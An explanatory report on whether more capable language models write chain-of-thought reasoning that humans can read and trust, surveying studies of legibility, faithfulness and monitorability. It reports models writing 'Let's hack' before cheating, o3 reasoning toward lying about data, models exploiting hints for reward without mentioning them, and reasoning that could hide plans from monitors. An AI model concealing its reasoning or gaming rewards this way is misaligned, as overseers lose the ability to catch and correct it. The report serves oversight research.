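# Does rising capability make model reasoning more or less legible to humans?

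## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be legible?

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow an AI system's reasoning. It matters because people now give language models long tasks to carry out alone, such as writing and running code, and one way to check on the models is to read their reasoning. It is disputed whether this gets easier or harder as models improve. In December 2025, OpenAI found in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that most leading models were fairly easy to check this way. A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties behind that result are weakening. Some of the confusion arises because "legible" and "capable" each have several meanings.

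A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The text so far enters as lists of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms in sequence. The network then gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

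A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. To do more, it can write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem. The text a model writes in this way before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or CoT.

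People first got chains of thought from ordinary chat models by asking them to "think step by step", whereas reasoning models write them because of their training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe. Developers take a model that already predicts text well, train it on examples of long worked reasoning, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result and nobody scores the reasoning text, so the chain of thought can take whatever form helps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, many of them from the leading labs, makes the point that training shapes this text much as it shapes the activity inside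 the network, only through what it contributes to a rewarded answer.

That leaves two places to look for the reasoning: the text and the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer during a forward pass. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists both as surfaces for oversight, along with a system's outward actions and its messages to other systems. The text is already in words, but researchers have to translate the activations, which consist of thousands of numbers per token. Superposition, the storage of more concepts than the network has dimensions, makes this translation harder.

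### One problem, four traces

A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 6 rolls on the floor and packs the rest in bags of 7. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 6. The table shows four invented runs in which a model gets it right. (A "trace" is the chain of thought from one run.)

| Run | Text before the answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain working | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. 48 − 6 = 42. 42 ÷ 7 = 6. | The steps as written |
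| Copied answer | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. 48 − 6 = 42. 42 ÷ 7 = 6. | An answer file in the same folder, which the model had opened |
| Garbled working | quad doz marrow 48, lantern shed six 42, sevenwise hex | The steps as written, odd as they look |
| Missing step | The rolls that survive fill the bags exactly, so 6. | A count of the surviving rolls, made inside the network |

Legibility is whether a given reader can follow the text as written, and only the garbled run clearly fails that test. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grade legibility from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow throughout) in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The score does not depend on correctness, so a confused trace that tries three wrong approaches can still get a 4 if a person can easily follow all of them.

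Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Emmons and colleagues grade it separately, from 0 to 4, and a run can score high on one grade and low on the other. The garbled run has good coverage because anyone who decodes it will find every step, while the run with the missing step is easy to read but has poor coverage.

Reasoning is faithful if the text reflects what actually produced the answer. The plain working and the working written around a copied answer are identical character for character, so careful reading can't show that only the first is faithful. Changing the number in the answer file from 6 to 9 and running the model again might. If the answer changes to 9, the written arithmetic didn't produce it.

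Other kinds of unfaithfulness need other experiments. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- The model settles on an answer and the text rationalises it afterwards. Testers plant a cue, like the answer file, and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model needs the extra tokens as room to compute, but the words do not match the computation. Testers alter or delete parts of the text and see whether accuracy falls.
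- The real content hides in word choice or word order. Testers reword the text, keep its apparent meaning, and again see whether accuracy falls.

All of these are indirect. Emmons and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure faithfulness directly, since nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare it with the text. This is partly why they grade legibility and coverage instead.

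Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer can see. It always concerns a particular question, such as whether the model used an answer file. If the model copied the answer without saying so, a monitor that reads only the text would miss this, but one that also has the log of opened files would catch it. For this reason, OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property, which depends on the monitor as well as the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, to cover actions, outputs and any other available evidence. A model could therefore stay monitorable by other means as its text becomes less legible, or its text could stay readable but no longer include the one thing a supervisor cares about.

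### Legible to whom

Most adults will fill in the missing 42 in the last run without noticing, but a seven-year-old will not. Emmons and colleagues therefore define legibility and coverage relative to a particular reader. Legibility is judged for a person who knows the same languages as the user who posed the question, and coverage for a person with that user's expertise, who should not have to add any non-trivial step. A fluent trace in Chinese scores 0 for legibility if the question was in English. They treat a human reader as giving a lower bound on monitorability in general, because an AI monitor may understand text that people cannot.

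An expert can fill in missing steps that would stop a layperson, and a model as strong as the writer can probably fill in most of the steps the writer left out. This makes an equally strong model a questionable judge of whether anyone else could follow the reasoning, yet researchers commonly use a strong model to grade legibility on behalf of humans. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) object to this practice and to earlier papers' inconsistent definitions of legibility. To measure legibility with weaker readers, they took traces from 12 open reasoning models, cut each one off at many points, gave the beginnings to two small models, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly.

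The twelve models differed in task accuracy, and the more accurate ones tended to write slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% and came eleventh for usefulness. But the pattern is looser than the paper's abstract suggests, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The usefulness measure is also closer to coverage than to legibility in the sense above, because a weak model can fail to finish a problem when the trace is opaque or when it is missing a step.

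### Four meanings of "more capable"

A model can be more capable because its pretraining was better. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers track it with loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next token equals that of a fair coin flip. More data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) both lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a shared yardstick for the industry and argues that the other methods of AI development mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

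A more capable model can also be one that has had more reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's chief science officer points out that loss does not reflect this extra training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Kaplan's figures, which appear in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that benchmark scores at a fixed perplexity rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

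More thinking time, in which a trained network writes for longer before it answers, also often improves its performance without changing its parameters.

Finally, task accuracy is what most people mean by capability, and it mixes the other three. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its benchmark index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which factor caused the acceleration.

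When OpenAI compared models at matched accuracy, a smaller model with more thinking time was generally easier to monitor than a larger one with little. For this pair, whether capability hurts legibility depends on how capability is measured. The two models are equal in accuracy, but the larger one had more pretraining and less thinking time.

### Why the text might be informative at all

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to carry real information. Hard tasks require models to think aloud (necessity), and models tend to do so even when a task doesn't require it (propensity).

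The necessity argument rests on how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Within a forward pass, results travel only upwards through the layers. While the network works on a new token, each layer can use what the layers beneath it computed for earlier tokens. A higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only when the model writes a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. A chain of dependent steps too long for the stack of layers must therefore go through the text at some point. The baker's problem has three such steps (48, then 42, then 6), which fit easily in one pass of a large network. A long proof or a many-stage computer intrusion presumably does not fit, so the text has to serve as working memory.

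This shows that the text contains something important, but not that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can, because models learned from human writing during pretraining and mostly still use words as humans do. They combine these two claims in the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks and that humans can, by default, understand it. They caution that this guarantees little, since the text might contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning.

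Propensity is a model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought and then done roughly that, which makes the misbehaviour easier for readers to spot. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this openness comes from necessity and how much from habit. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak added that researchers may overstate unfaithfulness because they often test models on problems that need no chain of thought, where the written reasoning can be just for show. Emmons and colleagues grade only hard problems that the model solved, partly to avoid this.

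Each reason could weaken as models improve, but through a different kind of improvement. Better pretraining weakens the argument from necessity, because a stronger network can do more in one pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence from several sources that points the same way. According to The Deep View, Pachocki told reporters at a briefing on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that more capable models do harder tasks with fewer language tokens or none, which reduces the ability to monitor the easier ones. A network with a fixed number of layers must still write out its reasoning on tasks too hard for a single pass, but fewer tasks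 are that hard as models improve. How much this matters depends on whether the dangerous tasks are among those that models become able to do without written reasoning.

More reinforcement learning threatens the other half of the property, that humans can understand the text. Under older training methods, people wrote or judged nearly all of the data. An outcome-based reward doesn't require the reasoning to stay in ordinary English, so the reasoning might drift away from it over a long enough training run. Korbak and colleagues present this as a risk, with some support from earlier experiments on smaller systems, which is separate from what has been measured in current models.

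Habit is the more fragile of the two supports. A penalty on length rewards a model for leaving steps out, and scoring the text for style or inoffensiveness rewards text that looks right. A model might also write differently if it has information that someone monitors its reasoning. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over its own chain of thought. Davies and Bearman stress that such control is different from concealment, because a model able to reshape its reasoning may never do so. More thinking time, by contrast, seems to help, since OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor.

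The two reasons also differ in how much evidence a clean trace provides. If a model cannot do a task without writing, and its text contains no sign of a plan to cheat, that is some evidence that there was no plan. If the model can do the task without writing, the same text is very weak evidence, since the plan could have stayed in the activations. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring in such cases can create a false sense of safety.

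## Can people still read the text that stronger models write?

People can usually still read what stronger models write. On hard exam questions, most recent reasoning models write text that a person could follow, and the best-known evidence to the contrary came partly from a badly configured server. But some models do write very strange text, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that the reasoning of its new model, Claude Mythos 5, was harder to read than that of earlier models. Even readable reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

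### Gibberish from one server

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had an AI judge score the legibility of reasoning traces from 14 models. R1 and R1-Zero, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, but wrote their final answers in coherent prose. Claude models' traces were notably more readable. Traces were less readable on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less readable traces than smaller ones with the same kind of training. If that held up, reasoning would be hardest to read when large models work on hard problems, which is when people most need to read it.

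Part of Jose's result did not hold up. R1 is an open-weight model, so any company can host it, and Jose used it through OpenRouter, which passes requests to competing hosts. In April 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026). The rest of the set-up stayed the same, with 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, three traces per question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Higher scores mean less legible text.

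| Host of R1 | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Answers correct | Answers incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No trace from the second host scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's traces had been worst, 78% of the first host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. The copy of R1 that wrote readable text therefore also gave fewer wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set the model up incorrectly.

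In a reply, Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper does not properly support some of its conclusions. Jose had earlier noticed that some hosts returned clean text, but had set them aside because OpenRouter labelled them as serving a compressed version of the model. As far as nostalgebraist can tell, both hosts in the table used the same compression. Jose thinks the QwQ results may depend less on the host, but is not confident. Any part of the trend with model size that depends on the R1 results is now in doubt.

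### What the cut shows

Jose also found that accuracy fell by 53% when the model had to answer from traces cut off at the point where they became too illegible. The fall could mean that the model was using the illegible text to reason, but it doesn't prove this.

But a cut removes everything after it, whether garbled or not. In the baker's problem, cutting the garbled trace after "quad doz marrow 48" removes the subtraction and the division, and so does cutting the plain trace after "48 rolls". A fair control would cut readable traces at the same point and compare the two falls in performance. Removing tokens also removes forward passes in which the network could have kept computing, whatever the words were. And some of the fall may occur because models rarely have to answer from half a trace.

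So the experiment shows that the later part of the trace mattered, but not that the strange words carried any content. In another test, which avoids this problem, Jose collected 100 traces for each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible attempts at a question were more often right. Overall, legibility and accuracy had very little correlation, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. The strange text therefore doesn't look like a code that generally helps the model. Jose still sees a reason to worry, because a model might get some use out of text that nobody can monitor, even if plain English would have worked better.

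### High scores on hard questions

Emmons and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They gave five reasoning models hard problems in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, kept the traces that led to correct answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them from 0 to 4. Legibility was 97.3% of the maximum for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and above 99% for the other four: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and R1. No trace got a legibility grade below 2. When the judge took points off, it was usually for repetition or a convoluted structure, and R1 occasionally switched into Chinese.

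Coverage was a little lower, ranging from 95.3% to 99.4%. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a final solution that its reasoning never mentioned. For these models, missing steps were a slightly bigger problem than unreadable ones.

A judge that gives everything a high score would also produce these results, so the researchers tested theirs on good traces they had deliberately damaged. They encoded the text, replaced words with random ones, switched language every few words, and imitated the odd style that other researchers had found in real traces. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%, depending on how bad the damage was. The judge can evidently detect gibberish, and it found none in the unaltered traces.

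R1 scored 99.2% in Emmons and colleagues' study, yet it was among the most garbled models in Jose's. Emmons and colleagues threw out wrong answers, which may explain part of the gap, since 42 of Jose's 60 worst R1 traces led to wrong answers. But the other 18 answers were at least partly right, so some gibberish should still have got past the filter. Together with the rerun, this makes a fault in the hosting more likely than a problem with the judge or the questions.

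The filter limits what the high scores mean, because a supervisor would also want to read the reasoning behind failures. Long tasks with tools may bring out problems that exam questions don't, and Emmons and colleagues warn that their scores could be too high for other kinds of work. The scores can't show whether legibility rises or falls with capability, because they are nearly identical and cover only five models from four developers.

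### Can a weaker reader use the text?

For their small-model test, Roytburg and colleagues used 84,396 traces, one from each of the 12 models on each of 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic. They call their measure transfer utility.

Let *f*(*W*, *p*, *x*) be 1 if weak model *W* solves problem *p* after seeing the first *x*% of the trace, and 0 if it fails. Averaging over the *n* problems and the two weak models gives a curve:

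*μ*(*x*) = ½ Σ*ᵂ* [ (1/*n*) Σ*ᵖ* *f*(*W*, *p*, *x*) ]

Transfer utility is the average height of this curve over the *N* points where they measured it:

transfer utility = (1/*N*) Σ*ˣ* *μ*(*x*)

Suppose the weak models succeed 20% of the time with a quarter of the trace, 40% with half, 70% with three quarters and 90% with all of it. The transfer utility is then (20 + 40 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 55%.

A trace that stated the answer in its first line would score very well, so the researchers also calculated the measure using only the text before the correct answer first appears. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84. It also changed little when they used other weak models as readers. A separate score measures whether the help comes steadily through the trace or all at once.

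The correlation of −0.39 between task accuracy and transfer utility makes the case that capable models' reasoning transfers less well look stronger than it is. The overall ranks in the paper's main table give a correlation of only about −0.17. Without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which rank first and second for accuracy but eleventh and ninth for transfer utility, the rank correlation is positive, at about 0.27. So the trend is due in large part to one developer's terse style, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an exception to it.

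The models whose traces help weak readers most tend to ramble. Kimi-K2-Thinking, R1 and QwQ all ranked in the top four, though they wrote roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per trace, repeated themselves and often backtracked. Jose had found the text of two of them garbled. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. Still, these traces were very useful to small models.

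Transfer utility also helped predict how well weak monitors could check traces in mathematics and logic, but it was less useful for traces that depend on facts.

### R1-Zero and o3

R1-Zero is the clearest early case of drift away from readable text, and the variable in this case is reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on readable worked examples. The model became good at reasoning, but it mixed languages within a single trace and was often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

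The reward worked, but it slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests. Switching languages may have helped the model a little. Or adding any second goal may reduce performance on the first, in which case the drop isn't evidence about whether mixing languages helps. Either way, the drop was small enough for DeepSeek to accept.

OpenAI's o3 reasons in stranger language. In September 2025, the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on catching models that scheme, which included long extracts from o3's chain of thought. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, quotes one where o3 is about to lie about scientific data and writes of "synergy customizing illusions". The model also often used the words "overshadow", "vantage", "marinade" and "disclaim". "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

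These words were more common when o3 answered science questions than when it was tested for scheming, so they were probably not a code for hiding bad intentions. On a chemistry question, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" among sensible remarks about molecules. The model was no better than people at explaining these words. When a user gave it a string of them to think about, o3 treated the string as a puzzle, tried ciphers and acronyms, and then repeated the same phrase fourteen times without connecting it to the string.

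OpenAI later released some traces that o3 produced after the reinforcement learning that made it good at solving problems but before its safety training. The long repetitive strings were much rarer in these traces, but the odd terms were already present, and some had changed meaning during training. So the odd terms and most of the repetition arose at different stages.

### Later models

Most models stronger than o3 do not write stranger text than o3, which is evidence against the idea that strange vocabulary comes with capability. In nostalgebraist's experience, a typical R1 trace on a GPQA question is long but fluent throughout, while o3 soon starts using a private vocabulary. R1 is not stronger than o3, but several later Gemini, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models are, and their English is still much more ordinary than o3's. This comparison relies on people reading samples by eye, since few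 developers publish large numbers of raw traces. OpenAI describes current models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

Claude models have long been the usual example of plain reasoning. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests this is because their chains of thought are much shorter than o3's, and because Anthropic used to apply training pressure to the text of older models, and newer models then learned from that text. Readers also can't always tell whether they are seeing Claude's raw reasoning or a summary, which would be easier to read. Plain English may therefore reflect a developer's training choices more than the model's ability.

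The trend among newer models is mixed. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script. That share is small, but it is about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they became more common when the reasoning broke down into loops.

The most substantial measurement from 2026 is in the system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5's behaviour, and had Claude Mythos Preview score the transcripts. Mythos 5 did clearly worse than Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on "illegible thinking", meaning text that is unlike a human's and hard to follow. But it was about level with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on unfaithful thinking, and much better than Sonnet 4.6, so the text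 had become harder to read without becoming more misleading.

Mythos 5's reasoning was hard to read mostly because it was dense, telegraphic and full of jargon. People who tried the model before its release had a similar complaint about its other writing. Almost completely illegible passages were rare. The worst that Anthropic found in several hundred thousand training transcripts came from a card puzzle. The model would start in understandable language and, in most of the long attempts, gradually shift into strings of card symbols, arrows, invented terms, skull emojis and occasional German curses. In the environments where this happened, it typically returned to normal prose just before using a tool or answering a person.

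This is evidence that a stronger model can be harder to read. We can't tell from it which kind of capability is responsible, because Mythos 5 differs from the older models in training as well as ability, but the pattern within the card puzzle points to long reasoning during reinforcement learning. That pattern also means that someone who reads only short traces, or only the last lines of long ones, could miss the problem.

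All these scores came from GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and a few small models, and none from a panel of people trying to follow the traces. An AI judge may give good scores to traces with jargon that a person couldn't understand. It may also be too harsh. Other researchers told Jose that GPT-4o had given bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow.

### Shorthand, drift or leftovers

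People who study these traces disagree about what the odd text is. It could be a useful shorthand, a drift in language that serves no purpose, or leftovers that training did not remove. Jose also lists disguise as a possible explanation. The answer affects what to expect from stronger models. A useful shorthand should spread as developers push for better results from fewer tokens, while leftovers should shrink as training improves. Drift could grow or shrink, depending on what developers do about it.

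DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty on length, and the model's traces get more clipped as they go on, with missing verbs and missing spaces. Despite the penalty, this shorthand didn't save tokens. In one logic puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", but "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A 92-token passage in this shorthand took only 89 tokens with the words written out in full.

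More likely, the model was imitating the notes people make when they work quickly. Stray Chinese phrases in model reasoning support this, because they sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make that mistake when they type Chinese by sound. Models don't type, so they presumably picked it up from human text. This shorthand is a nuisance, but people can learn to read it because it is modeled on human writing.

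Drift, the risk that Korbak and colleagues raised, can happen even when it brings no benefit, because an outcome-based reward does nothing to preserve ordinary usage. The shifted meanings in o3's early traces fit this account well. This kind of drift can be worse for a supervisor than obvious gibberish, because the words still look familiar and a reader may not realise that their meanings have changed.

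Unreadable phrases in a model's reasoning may be leftovers from reinforcement learning. Training usually rewards a whole attempt, so a useless phrase in a successful attempt gets reinforced along with the steps that led to the success. Meta reported something like this when it trained CWM, an open-weight coding model. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in training, but it could increase later, once some attempts that contained it had succeeded. A model can come to depend slightly on such meaningless phrases because it has always reasoned with them present, and deleting them would then hurt its performance.

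Each of the three explanations probably fits some of the evidence. The fourteen repetitions in o3's trace look like leftovers, especially since such loops were much rarer before safety training. Its altered vocabulary looks like drift. The card puzzle is the best candidate for a useful shorthand, since many of the symbols seem to keep track of the game. For example, "K♣→t2" presumably moves the king of clubs to the second column. A patient reader who knew the puzzle could perhaps decode a fair amount of the text, but not the skulls.

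## Does a larger model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A larger model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer mainly when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. If a large model can do the task without writing out steps, the steps it writes often make no difference to the answer. On tasks too long to do that way, the answer does follow from the written steps, and tests so far show no sign that larger models use them less. The best-known evidence that large models' reasoning is less faithful relies on a measure that gives a bad score to any model that can answer correctly without written reasoning.

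### Tampering with the text

That evidence dates from 2023, before reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a chat model with 175 billion parameters reason step by step through eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer, the remaining sentences had not affected it.
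- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model carry on from there.
- They had a language model reword the start of the text, in case the phrasing held hidden information.
- They replaced the whole text with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra forward passes.

The last two tests were reassuring. Accuracy stayed about the same after the rewording, and the dots were no better than having no text. But the results of the first two tests varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

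To study the effect of size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of answers that stay the same with and without a chain of thought. They tested models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of the eight tasks, this share was lowest for the 13-billion-parameter model and rose for both smaller and larger models. Smaller models got little or no benefit from writing out their reasoning, and larger ones increasingly reached the same answer without it. On addition problems, unchanged answers became more common as the models got larger and as the sums got easier.

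Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning text that a model writes once its conclusion is settled. They acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no separate way to see the model's internal reasoning. They therefore found less evidence of faithfulness in their large models, but did not show that these models were less faithful.

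### Why a model that knows the answer looks unfaithful

Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions right without a chain of thought and 90 right with one, while a large model gets 90 right without one and 95 with one. Each question has one right answer, so a model that is right both times has given the same answer twice. The small model must therefore give the same answer twice on at least 40 + 90 − 100 = 30 questions, and the large model on at least 90 + 95 − 100 = 85.

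The large model's unfaithfulness score is therefore at least 85%, no matter what reasoning it writes. If someone deletes the written steps of the baker's problem, a large model still answers 6, even if it went through the same steps internally.

The measure has a different problem with weak models. A model that answers A to every question never changes its answer, so it also looks unfaithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for this. Let *U* be the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Let *N* be the share on which it picks the same letter twice, both times without a chain of thought, when the answer options are in a different order the second time. Then:

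normalised unfaithfulness = *U* / *N*

For the model that always answers A, *U* and *N* are both 100%, so its score is 1. The large model in the example still picks the right option when its letter changes. With four options, the right one keeps its old letter about a quarter of the time, so *N* is roughly 25% and the score is at least 85 / 25 = 3.4. The correction fixes the problem with weak models, but a model that knows the answers still gets a bad score.

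Bentham and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the V became much shallower after the correction. In Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models looked less faithful with or without the correction. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the unfaithfulness score before the correction and 74% after it.

A measure that follows accuracy this closely provides little information about faithfulness. Bentham and colleagues advise against using changed answers to measure faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful.

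### Altering a step that the model needs

A better test would use a task that models can't do without writing, and where the researcher knows the correct result of every step. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open models a puzzle with the letters A to D in four boxes and a list of 2 to 24 swaps. The models wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. The model was using its text if its final answer fit the altered arrangement, and was keeping track of the boxes some other way if it still got the true answer.

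The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the alteration 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the largest, with 14 billion. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Without written steps, even the models that were good at the puzzle did no better than chance when it had four or more swaps.

Xin concludes that larger models rely on their text more, but this slightly overstates what the figures show, because the small models were probably relying on their text too and were just worse at using it. When the small models failed to follow the alteration, they rarely got back to the true answer and mostly just made another mistake. No model got back to it more than 6% of the time, and a blind guess among the 24 possible arrangements would be right about 4% of the time. Xin partly allows for such mistakes by counting only problems where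 the model's own steps had been right up to the alteration, which raises the smallest chat model's rate of following it from 18% to 44%. But a model can still make a mistake after that point. For oversight, it matters more that the large models showed no sign of ignoring their text.

This holds only while the task is too long for the model to do internally. On puzzles with two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 chat model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects models to rely less on short chains of thought as this ability grows. Models with 14 billion parameters are small by current standards. Xin also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the test doesn't cover long reasoning.

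Xin also discusses a seemingly conflicting result from 2026, in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that errors inserted into mathematical reasoning do less harm to larger models. But in a maths problem, the original numbers are usually still in the question, so a strong model can notice the error and redo the step. In the box puzzle, a model would have to redo every swap from the beginning without writing anything down.

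### Planted hints

These tests show whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text leaves out something else that affected the answer. Planted cues, like the answer file in the baker's problem, can reveal such omissions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues swayed older chat models such as GPT-3.5, which then gave reasons that didn't mention the cues.

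In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models. In one, they told the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases where the model switched its answer to D, and an AI judge decided whether the chain of thought described the professor's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. The table shows how often models described the influence of four cues.

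| Cue | QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3, its ordinary chat model, from the same pretrained network, which makes them the most useful comparison. R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, and V3 only 7%. Size and pretraining can't explain this gap, so it must come from the later training.

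Chua and Evans suggest that the usual training of chat models leads them to leave the cue out of their reasoning. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. A tidy argument for D may score higher than an admission that the model went along with a professor. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as the reward model, it preferred the responses that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, since they had no access to the reward models developers used.

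Further reinforcement learning may not make written reasoning much more faithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. When hints swayed the models' answers in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning improved faithfulness modestly at first, but the gains then levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

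Young ran hint tests on 12 open reasoning models and found 10,276 cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Each model acknowledged the hint in between 40% and 90% of its cases. Size explained only 7% of the variation between models, and Young attributes more of it to training and model family. Accuracy seems to matter more than size. In Young's figures, models that were more accurate on the questions without hints generally acknowledged the hints more often (a correlation of about 0.7), which is the opposite of what the 2023 measure would suggest. Newer models also acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 90% of cases, compared with 75% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 68%, compared with 56% for QwQ. But the sample is small, and the models differ in training as well as ability.

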